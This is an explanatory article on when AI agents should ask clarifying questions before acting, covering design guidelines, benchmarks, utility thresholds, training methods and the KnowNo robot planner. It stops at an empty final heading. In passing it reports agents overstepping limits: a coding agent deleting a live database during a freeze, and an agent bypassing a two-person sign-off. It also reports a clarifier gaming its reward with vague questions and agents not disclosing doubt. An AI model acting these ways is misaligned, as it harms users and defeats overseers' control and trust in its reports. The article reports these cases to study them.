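# How AI Assistants Ask Before Acting, and Whether It Prevents Errors

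## What it means for an assistant to ask before acting

AI assistants that once only answered questions now also cancel orders, book flights, edit files and send messages for their users. Researchers call these systems *agents*, meaning AI systems that use tools to act on a user's behalf. People give agents brief instructions that leave a lot out, much as they do with each other. The agent can guess the missing details, or before acting it can ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question about what the user wants or knows.

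A shopper might type "cancel my order" to a store's assistant when they have three open orders: a kettle, running shoes, and a birthday present that ships tonight.

If the agent guesses among the three orders and nothing favors one over another, it will be wrong two times in three. A wrong guess cancels an order the shopper wanted and lets the unwanted one ship. The shopper may not find out until the parcel arrives, because the message "Your order is cancelled" looks the same whichever order the agent picked.

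An open question ("Which order do you mean?") avoids this, but the shopper has to remember which orders are open and describe the right one. The description may still be ambiguous. If the kettle and the shoes both date from last week, "the one from last week" forces the agent to ask again. A numbered list is easier for the shopper. The agent shows the kettle as 1, the shoes as 2 and the present as 3, and the shopper types "2", which can mean only one record. Lists fail when the right answer is not on them. Someone who meant a fourth order, placed under another email address, needs a way to say so. Microsoft's *Disambiguate customer intents*, a guide for people who build chat agents, suggests adding an option such as "None of these" for that case.

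*Disambiguation* means settling which of several possible readings or matches the user meant. In its guidelines for designers of AI products, Microsoft (2019) recommends that a system uncertain about a user's goals either disambiguate or "gracefully degrade" its services, which means doing less. The longer version, *Scope services when in doubt*, gives the example of a phone assistant unsure whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong Bill. The advice requires designers to build a system that can compute its own uncertainty, because an assistant that is confident in the wrong Bill will not ask.

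### Three kinds of gap

An *underspecified request* leaves out a detail the agent needs. For example, "Book a table for Friday" doesn't give the time or the number of guests, so the agent should ask for them.

A request can also seem complete to the user but fit several records, as when a shopper with three orders says "Cancel my order." An *ambiguous match* is a reference that fits more than one record, person or action. The agent's best response is to show the possible matches and the details that distinguish them.

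The remaining kind involves a *confirmed value*, a detail such as a date, address or budget that the user has stated or approved earlier. If a traveler sets a limit of $100 a night and later asks for a hotel at $140, the new request is in *conflict* with the old limit. The traveler may have changed their mind or forgotten the limit, so the agent should show both values and ask which one to use. Asking "What is your budget?" would be less useful, because the agent already has an answer and the question doesn't tell the traveler about the conflict.

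Test designers use much the same categories. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps planted in its coding and database tasks into missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick. Another asks about "countries in the Middle East", a phrase that covers different countries for different people. A third asks for statistics on northern California schools and then names southern ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, also has categories for a missing parameter, an ambiguous action and conflicting constraints.

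The categories overlap. For example, the Middle East question could also be described as a missing list of countries. Both sets of contradictions include conflicts within the instructions. To notice a conflict with something the user confirmed twenty minutes ago, an agent also has to look back through the conversation.

### From noticing the gap to reporting back

A *clarification flow* is the series of steps an assistant follows to get missing information from the user before acting. A full flow has six stages: notice what is missing, look it up if possible, ask the user, interpret the answer, act, and report what happened.

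An agent often has to look into a task before it can notice that information is missing. "Cancel my order" looks complete until the agent opens the account. Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on their database tasks with and without access to the database. Its questions covered 11% of the gaps planted in the tasks when it had only the written task, and 61% when it could also inspect the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore probably miss most of what it needed to ask.

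An assistant can fill some gaps without asking the user. If the account shows only one open order, for example, it doesn't need to ask which order the user means. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should look when a read-only call (one that changes nothing) can settle the matter, and ask when none can. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly separates gaps an agent can research from matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In its example, Claude is filing someone's travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Claude can find the cap in that document, but only the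 traveler can tell it whether they would rather contest the charge or pay the difference.

Looking something up helps only if the lookup reveals the problem. If a store's search tool returns only the first matching order and gives no sign of the others, the assistant will see one order even if there are three.

The assistant then asks a question, which helps only if the answer can distinguish between the candidates. Zhao and colleagues built a case in which two customers of a shop share both a name and a zip code. Even if the user gives both facts truthfully, the agent still needs the street address to identify the right customer. Telling agents to ask is not enough to make them ask useful questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted to seek clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact.

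After asking a question, an assistant has to interpret the reply. A shopper who answers "the shoes, and can you also change my address" has made both a choice and a new request, and Microsoft warns that replies with too much detail can send a chat agent down the wrong path. Some users will choose none of the options. Microsoft's *Work with system topics* describes how Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building chat agents, handles this. The agent shows a list under the words "To clarify, did you mean:". If the user chooses none of the items, the agent asks them to rephrase, by default twice, and then starts to transfer the conversation to a human representative. This limit guards against an endless loop of clarification requests, which Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* (2021), a companion to the guideline on doubt, identifies as a pitfall.

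Even a good question can fail to prevent an error if the assistant asks it after acting. Liu and colleagues describe a travel agent instructed to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models canceled the flight first, found that no suitable seat existed, and then told the user, who now had no flight.

A good report from an agent says what it did, such as "I cancelled the running shoes" rather than "Done", so that the shopper can object. Zhao and colleagues consider such disclosure a legitimate alternative to asking if the user can still undo the action. Agents seem to act without asking but often omit the disclosure. When the researchers gave 13 agents a tool for undoing their actions, those that had been holding back acted more often. Yet of the 12 agents that acted after a search had counted a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half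 of those runs.

### Questions, approval prompts and interruptions

A clarifying question gives the user one of several chances to steer an agent. In an *approval prompt*, the agent requests permission for an action it has already chosen ("Cancel the order for running shoes? Allow or deny."). In an *interruption*, the user steps in unasked, for instance by pressing a stop button when the agent opens the wrong order. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role they leave to the user, and three of their five roles correspond to these three forms of steering. The consultant supplies preferences and direction when the agent asks, the approver grants or refuses permission, and the observer watches and can stop the agent. They treat the choice among these roles as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

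Questions and approval prompts can look alike on the screen, but the user's answers give the agent different information. If the shopper types "2" in reply to a question, that identifies the order to cancel, whereas denying permission to cancel the shoes rules out only that order and leaves two to choose from.

All three count as *human oversight* because each lets a person change what the agent does before the task is over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, also counts questions as oversight, listing clarification of intent among its grounds for oversight, along with human authority and contextual judgment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy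 in practice* (2026) calls the stops that an agent makes on its own initiative "an important kind of oversight", though Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The concession points to a weakness in counting questions as oversight. The agent decides when to ask and what to ask about, so its questions can address only gaps it has noticed. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database during a freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its study of 695 documented incidents. The founder had ruled out such changes, so the instruction left nothing to clarify.

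An approval prompt before the deletion might have caught it. A designer can attach a prompt to every deletion or payment, whether or not the agent is in doubt, but its usefulness depends on what it shows and whether the person reads it. "Cancel order 48213?" means little to a shopper who remembers only that they ordered shoes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. Asking about each step creates a different problem, because users tune out repeated prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own products. An agent may also get around the checkpoint. In another incident that Wang and colleagues cite, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a sign-off that required two people, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline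 for about thirteen hours.

A person who can interrupt an agent can in principle catch any error, including those that neither the agent nor its designer foresaw. But that person must be watching, understand what is on the screen, and have time to act. A shopper may well stop an agent halfway through a long comparison of shoes. But an agent can cancel an order with one call to the store's system, and the shopper learns of it only afterwards. The people who lost the cloud service in China had no way to stop the agent because they had never used it.

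### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent is *under-asking* when it acts on a guess instead of asking a necessary question, and *over-asking* when it asks even though the request was clear or the answer would change nothing. The canceled kettle shows the harm under-asking can do. Over-asking wastes time and, according to Microsoft, can make a conversation feel like an interrogation. A calendar assistant was already calculating how to weigh these two problems against each other in 1999.

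A test that looks at only one of these errors is easy to beat, since an agent that asks about everything never under-asks. Trinh and colleagues score both. *Recall* is the share of planted gaps that the agent's questions resolve, so under-asking lowers it. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that hit a gap, so over-asking lowers that. They combine the two as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

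In their example, an agent asks fifty questions and resolves four of five gaps, giving it 80% recall, 8% precision, and a score of 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also penalize needless questions. They pair each clear task with a near-identical one in which the agent should ask or decline, and give credit only when it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always holds back scores zero.

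The same agents can both fail to ask for missing information and ask for information they already have. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for a range of simulated users, who omitted the most from their requests when they were seeking information. On these information-seeking tasks, only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked any questions in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions that all models asked across the benchmark, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had omitted.

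A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person in a test and answers the agent's questions. Most tests use simulated users because thousands of runs with real people would cost too much, and because a simulated user can give every agent the same answer to the same question.

Some simulated users answer more reliably than others. Trinh and colleagues use a fixed model that checks whether a question targets one of the planted gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* answer more freely, and 78% of their answers added details that the task did not contain, while 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others, so when an agent seems not to benefit from asking, the simulated user's answer may sometimes be the cause.

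## How a 1999 calendar assistant weighed asking against acting

LookOut was a Microsoft research system that ran on top of Outlook, read a user's email, and helped schedule the meetings mentioned in it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut chose among three responses each time the user opened a message. It could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or open Outlook's calendar and fill in an appointment.

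To fill in an appointment, LookOut searched the message for dates and times. It interpreted "tomorrow" in yesterday's message as today. If it couldn't find a specific day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. This was an early example of doing less when in doubt, which Microsoft later recommended to designers. The user could correct the appointment before saving it, so a wrong guess was little more than an annoyance.

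LookOut based its choice on how likely the user was to want the calendar. A text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, calculated this probability for each new message. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example for the classifier to learn from.

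In one mode an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user said nothing, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It waited longer for a reply when the user was more likely to want help.

### From a probability to a decision

Horvitz gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

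| LookOut's response | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Asking first is slightly worse than making the appointment immediately if the user wants one, because they have to reply. If they don't want one, the question is a nuisance, but less of one than a calendar window covering their work.

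LookOut doesn't know which column applies, so it weights the two by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected utilities are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{do nothing:}\quad & 0.4p + 1.0(1-p) = 1 - 0.6p \\
\text{ask:}\quad & 0.9p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 + 0.1p \\
\text{act:}\quad & 1.0p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p
\end{aligned}
$$

Each is a straight line, and the best response changes where two lines cross. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.8 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.29. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.86. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 86%, and act when it is above 86%.

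Both thresholds have the same form. Let *h* be the harm that the bolder response does if the user lacks the goal, and *b* its benefit if the user has it. The bolder response is better once *p* exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+b}$$

*h* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5 for asking rather than doing nothing, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 for acting rather than asking. LookOut therefore needs much higher confidence to act than to ask.

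The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is absorbed in other work. If the utility of that outcome drops from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises to 0.89. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help. If the utility of that outcome drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold for asking falls to 0.20.

Asking can also be so disruptive that it is never worthwhile. If asking had a utility of 0.6 for a user who wanted an appointment and 0.5 for one who didn't, LookOut should act when the probability that the user wanted one was above 57%, do nothing when it was lower, and never ask. Horvitz supplied default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

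### A simpler rule, with numbers

LookOut had to infer whether the user wanted it to do anything. By contrast, when a shopper types "cancel my order", only which order they mean is unclear, so the agent mainly has to choose between asking and acting on its best guess.

Let *p* now be the probability that the best guess is right, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *c* the cost of a question. Acting on the guess loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking loses *c*, provided the user always answers correctly. The agent should therefore ask when

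$$(1-p)L > c$$

Put another way, it should act without asking only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents in time and annoyance, and the agent's best guess is 90% likely to be right. The stakes then decide what it should do:

| Wrong action | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
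| Adds a calendar entry the user can delete | $1 | $0.10 | Act | 50% |
| Cancels an order the shop can restore | $5 | $0.50 | Either | 90% |
| Cancels a birthday present | $40 | $4.00 | Ask | 98.75% |
| Cancels a nonrefundable flight | $400 | $40.00 | Ask | 99.9% |

If the agent can only guess blindly among three open orders, it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than 75 cents.

An undo button reduces the loss from a mistake only if the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose restoring the birthday present takes a dollar's worth of effort, but the shopper loses $40 if the error is caught too late. If the agent reports exactly which order it canceled, the shopper might catch 95% of mistakes in time. The average loss from a mistake is then $2.95, and at 90% confidence a guess costs about 30 cents, less than a question. If the agent reports only "Done" and the shopper catches half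 of its mistakes, the average loss is $20.50 and a guess costs about $2.05, more than a question, so the agent should ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds a similar comparison into an agent called REVOIR. REVOIR simulates what would happen if it asked before acting, and if it acted and the user then corrected it. It asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question.

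### When the user's answer may be wrong

The rule so far assumes that a question always settles the matter. But people misremember what they ordered, misread lists and click the top option out of habit. Let *e* be the probability that the user's answer leads to a wrong action. Asking then loses *c* + *eL*, and the agent should ask when

$$(1-p-e)L > c$$

If the agent is 90% confident and users answer wrongly 5% of the time, it should still ask about the birthday present, because guessing loses $4.00 on average and asking loses $2.50. For the $5 order, guessing is now better, because it loses 50 cents and asking loses 75. If users answer wrongly 10% of the time, they are wrong as often as the agent, so a question is never worth asking if the agent simply follows the answer, however high the stakes.

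One question may not be enough before a very expensive action. For the $400 flight, asking cuts the expected loss from $40.00 to $20.50, which is still a lot to risk on a possible mistake.

An agent can catch more mistakes by comparing the user's answer with its own guess. Suppose there are two open orders, the agent's guess is 90% likely to be right, and the user picks the wrong order 5% of the time. The answer will match the guess in 86% of cases, and the agent can then be 99.4% sure of the order. In the other 14%, there is a 32% chance that the guess was right and the user picked the wrong order. These mismatches include nine in ten of the user's mistakes. Before a high-stakes action, the agent should therefore point out any mismatch and ask once more, but accept a matching answer without asking again.

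Tests of clarifying questions often leave out user error. In the shopping test in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model gains 1 point for picking the right item, loses 1 for picking the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. A wrong pick therefore scores 2 points lower than a right one, so a question that would identify the right item is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. The scripted user always answers correctly. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that real users can be vague or wrong, and that they have not yet tested how their models would cope.

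### Why language models guess

Horvitz built the choice between asking and acting into LookOut. A language model has no step for making this choice unless someone adds one, and several features of its training make it more likely to answer immediately.

An agent uses a tool by writing a *call*, a line of text with slots for details such as a city or a date. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to invent a value when the user hasn't supplied one. For example, a model asked "How is today's weather" needs a location to call the weather service, but the user hasn't given one. The paper attributes the invented values to models learning to write by predicting the next piece of text, though it doesn't test this explanation. The explanation is plausible because a complete call looks more like the text a model has learned from than a call with an empty slot does.

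To see what people leave out, the researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 online services. Among the faulty instructions, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% had several possible meanings. They then created a test called Noisy ToolBench by adding the same kinds of faults to clear instructions.

With a standard step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of the cases with missing information and 18% of those with several meanings. A prompt telling it to check for gaps before each call raised these figures to 90% and 80%. Its final answers improved much less, from 34% to 36% correct when information was missing and from 16% to 30% when there were several meanings, which shows that an agent can ask the right question and still fail at the task. o3-mini, a model trained to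 reason at length, gained more. It never asked without the prompt, but with it the model asked the expected question in 78% of the cases with missing information, and its correct answers there rose from 16% to 52%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A later stage of training may also discourage questions. Developers typically collect pairs of replies to the same message, mark the better one, and train the model to produce more replies like it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this makes models guess instead of asking. A rater who sees only the next reply can't tell what a question would have led to, so a complete answer based on an assumption looks better. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) makes the same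 argument and calls the resulting behavior "myopic".

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found some evidence for this. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of preferences, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on these preferences and tested it on transcripts of emotional-support conversations. As training went on, the timing of its clarifying questions matched that of the human supporters less and less.

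Telling a model to ask more questions may not fix its timing. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this instruction, the share of its replies with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. Its choice of when to ask still matched theirs poorly.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that a model timed its questions badly even without such a prompt. They had a small Qwen model act as a shopping assistant but didn't tell it that it had to identify an item. It asked a question on 51.9% of the turns that didn't need one and failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous turns. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. It scored 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a model that never asked.

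### Training models to ask at the right time

One remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user answers it. Zhang and colleagues simulate several users who send the same words but mean different things. Each user answers the model's question, and the researchers check whether the next reply gives that user the right answer. They prefer whichever opening reply satisfies the most users. If a question and a direct answer tie, they prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Training on these preferences improved answers by 4 to 5% on the researchers' measure, compared with training on standard preferences.

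Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained their model on the choices of an ideal questioner that knew the right item. The trained model asked on every ambiguous turn and on no clear ones, and scored 0.938. But the test makes it easy to decide when to ask, because it gives the model a list of candidates, and the list for a clear turn has only one item. An agent that searches a store's records, by contrast, has to find the candidates itself.

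These methods produce a single habit of asking, but the rule calls for behavior that changes with the cost of a question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tell the model that cost as a number. Their assistant can answer directly, ask a question, or give several answers, one for each possible meaning. It tries to maximize

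$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The penalty for asking a question, α, is 0, 2 or 20 points, and β sets the penalty for each word, which keeps the assistant from covering every meaning in a long reply. The assistant does better to ask a question if the answer would raise expected accuracy by more than α. This is the same rule as before, with α in place of *c* and the gain in accuracy in place of the avoided loss.

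The researchers trained the assistant using two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. One copy played the assistant and the other a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. The pair held many conversations about each query at different costs. Because a lucky guess can score well in a single conversation, the researchers averaged the rewards for each course of action, such as asking and then answering, across the possible meanings. They trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed the highest-scoring course, and repeated the process three times.

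They tested it on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, and PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. One AmbigQA question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without saying whether it means the men's or the women's team. The table shows the results for ambiguous questions, averaged over the different costs:

| Assistant | AmbigQA: reward | AmbigQA: asked | PACIFIC: reward | PACIFIC: asked |
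|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 0% | 42.4 | 0% |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 100% | 45.5 | 100% |
| Untrained, with costs in the prompt | −34.5 | 67% | 11.5 | 18% |
| Trained with costs | 6.6 | 40% | 54.3 | 43% |

The untrained assistant did worse than one that never asked, partly because it often gave long answers covering several meanings. It also didn't respond sensibly to the penalty for asking questions, and on AmbigQA it asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained assistant asked less often and adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

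Training also improved the questions the assistant asked. In one PACIFIC example, the user asks in which year "Transition costs and project assets" fell below 100 million, but the table lists that item under two categories. The trained assistant asked which category the user meant and found the right year, 2020. The untrained one asked what "less than 100 million" meant and answered 2018.

The trained assistant still asked for clarification on about 26% of the clear AmbigQA questions and 21% of the clear PACIFIC ones. Some of this was harmless, since asking carried no penalty in a third of the settings. A bigger limitation for agents is that both tests involve only answering questions, where a mistake only lowers accuracy. An assistant can also give two answers and let the user choose, which isn't an option for an agent deciding which of two orders to cancel.

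### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate small model, the "clarifier", to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They test it in a modified version of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for a simulated shop and airline. The user's opening request is vague. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and asks either one question or none.

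Its reward measures how much the exchange helps a model predict what the user really wants:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{N}\log P(G \mid x)$$

*G* is a written description of the user's true goal, *N* is its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and *x* is the conversation so far. *Q* is the question and *A* is the user's answer. The formula compares the probability the model assigns to the true goal before and after the exchange. A useful answer gives a positive reward, and staying silent gives zero.

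In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the gray sneakers, the answer adds nothing, and the average log-probability of the goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer names the gift card, and the log-probability rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. That reward means the average probability per token nearly doubled.

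The clarifier learned to exploit a loophole in the reward by repeatedly asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", because the standard simulated user would reveal more of its goal in reply. For training, the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all." They kept the standard user for the final tests.

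A clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only on shop conversations, was tested with five agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3%. With an untrained clarifier of 8 billion parameters, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the average was 23.0%. Most of the trained clarifier's improvement came on the airline tasks, where success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%, or fewer than three extra tasks out of 50.

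The gain is small partly because missing information was only one of the agents' problems. One agent succeeded on only 18.0% of tasks even when it had the user's full instructions from the start, compared with 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 15.4% with neither. The clarifier's questions therefore gave the agent most of the benefit of having full instructions.

Some questions also came too late. One airline customer asked for a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", without saying whether the limit covered the upgrade alone or the total cost. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. The price was within budget, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that customers must confirm such changes.

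Unlike Horvitz's rule, this reward doesn't account for how much a question burdens the user or how much harm a mistake would do. The value of a detail depends only on how much it helps predict the user's goal, whether getting it wrong would ruin a trip or hardly matter. REVOIR avoids this problem by estimating how much an answer would improve the outcome. Deng and colleagues say that a deployed agent should also consider the burden on the user. Calculating their reward also requires knowing the user's true goal, which a benchmark can supply but a real customer-service log usually can't.

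### Reliable probabilities and the cost of interrupting

To apply Horvitz's rule, an agent needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. LookOut had to estimate only whether a message called for the calendar, and it could check its estimates against what the user did next. A general-purpose agent has to judge many kinds of request, often without learning whether it guessed right.

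Calibration matters most when mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs $40 and a question costs 50 cents, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 98.75% confident. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time will skip the question, saving 50 cents but losing an average of $4.00 to mistakes each time.

Designers can instead set a confidence level below which the agent asks, but Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such thresholds brittle because each task needs its own. Their agents weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the effort it requires from the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. The next section describes a robot planner that takes another approach, statistically calibrating a short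 list of options.

The rule also needs a figure for how much each question burdens the user. A fixed figure would miss much of this burden, which depends on more than the number of questions. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring in 75% of their answers, excluding ties. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers.

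*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) lists three drawbacks of asking, which are the interruption from a notification, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay to the task while the agent waits. The delay can easily be the largest. If the shopper is asleep, a question about the birthday present may take almost no effort to answer, but the present will ship before they see the question.

The penalty a researcher sets for asking questions can also change which model looks best. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes models for each extra turn. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user meant but asked so many questions that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before replying, came close to the best possible score. Without the penalty, K2-Think V2 would have scored much higher.

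Horvitz used measurements to decide when LookOut should interrupt. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could learn an individual user's timing. But the utilities for unwanted questions and unwanted appointments were default values that users could change.

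## A robot that offers a short list when several readings fit

KnowNo is a method that lets a robot decide whether to follow an instruction on its own or ask a person to choose from a short list. Unlike Horvitz's rule, it doesn't need calibrated probabilities, which language models often lack. A designer sets how often the robot should be right, and KnowNo uses a few hundred solved tasks to work out when the robot must ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). They believe it was the first to use *conformal prediction* in language-based planning. This statistical technique turns a model's guesses into a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

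### From an instruction to a list

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo gives a language model the instruction, a text description of what the robot sees, and a few examples from other situations. The model writes four different options for the next step. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to choose the correct letter and records the probability the model assigns to each one.

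Language models tend to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. Scoring letters rather than whole sentences avoids this bias. When the researchers scored whole sentences, a simulated robot asked for help every time an instruction contained a vague number, such as "a few blocks". With letters, it asked 79% of the time for the same target success rate.

KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least as high as a threshold. Ren and colleagues give these scores for the two bowls, with a threshold of 0.21:

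| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" If only one had remained, the robot would have acted without asking. In another example, the robot sees an apple and a dirty sponge, and the person says "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. Putting the apple in the compost scores 0.56, and putting the sponge in the landfill bin scores 0.20. With the same threshold, the robot would compost the apple without asking.

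### Where the threshold comes from

To set the threshold, a designer collects a *calibration set*, which is a sample of tasks whose correct options people have already marked. KnowNo runs the model on each task and calculates how badly it did:

$$s = 1 - (\text{probability the model gave the correct option})$$

Suppose that on nine calibration tasks, the model's probabilities for the correct option were 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.09. The scores *s*, from best to worst, are 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.53, 0.79 and 0.91. If the designer wants the list to contain the correct option at least 80% of the time, KnowNo takes the eighth score, 0.79, and keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

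The eighth score is the right one because, if a tenth task comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the score is 0.79 or lower, so the correct option has a probability of at least 0.21 and makes the list.

In general, with *N* calibration tasks and an acceptable error rate ε, KnowNo uses the score at position

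$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the *quantile*, written *q̂*. The list *C* then satisfies

$$C = \{\text{options with probability} \ge 1-\hat q\,\}, \qquad P(\text{correct option is in } C) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The second expression is the *coverage* guarantee. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks, so for an error rate of 15%, the formula uses the 341st of the 400 scores. With a target of exactly 85%, about one calibration set in a hundred would, by chance, give a true coverage of roughly 81% or less, so they aimed somewhat higher to be 99% sure of reaching the target. Labeling 400 single-step tasks took about an hour and a half.

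The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives correct options low probabilities during calibration, which lowers the threshold and makes the lists longer. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favored the letters D and E whatever the options were. Both models produced the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot needed help on 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

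The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. Strictly, the old and new tasks must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A store that calibrates its assistant in June and uses it in December, when many orders are gifts, may break this assumption.

A task with several steps also breaks it, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Calibrating each step separately would also let errors accumulate. If three independent steps are each right 85% of the time, all three are right only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its worst step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

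### What asking did for the robots

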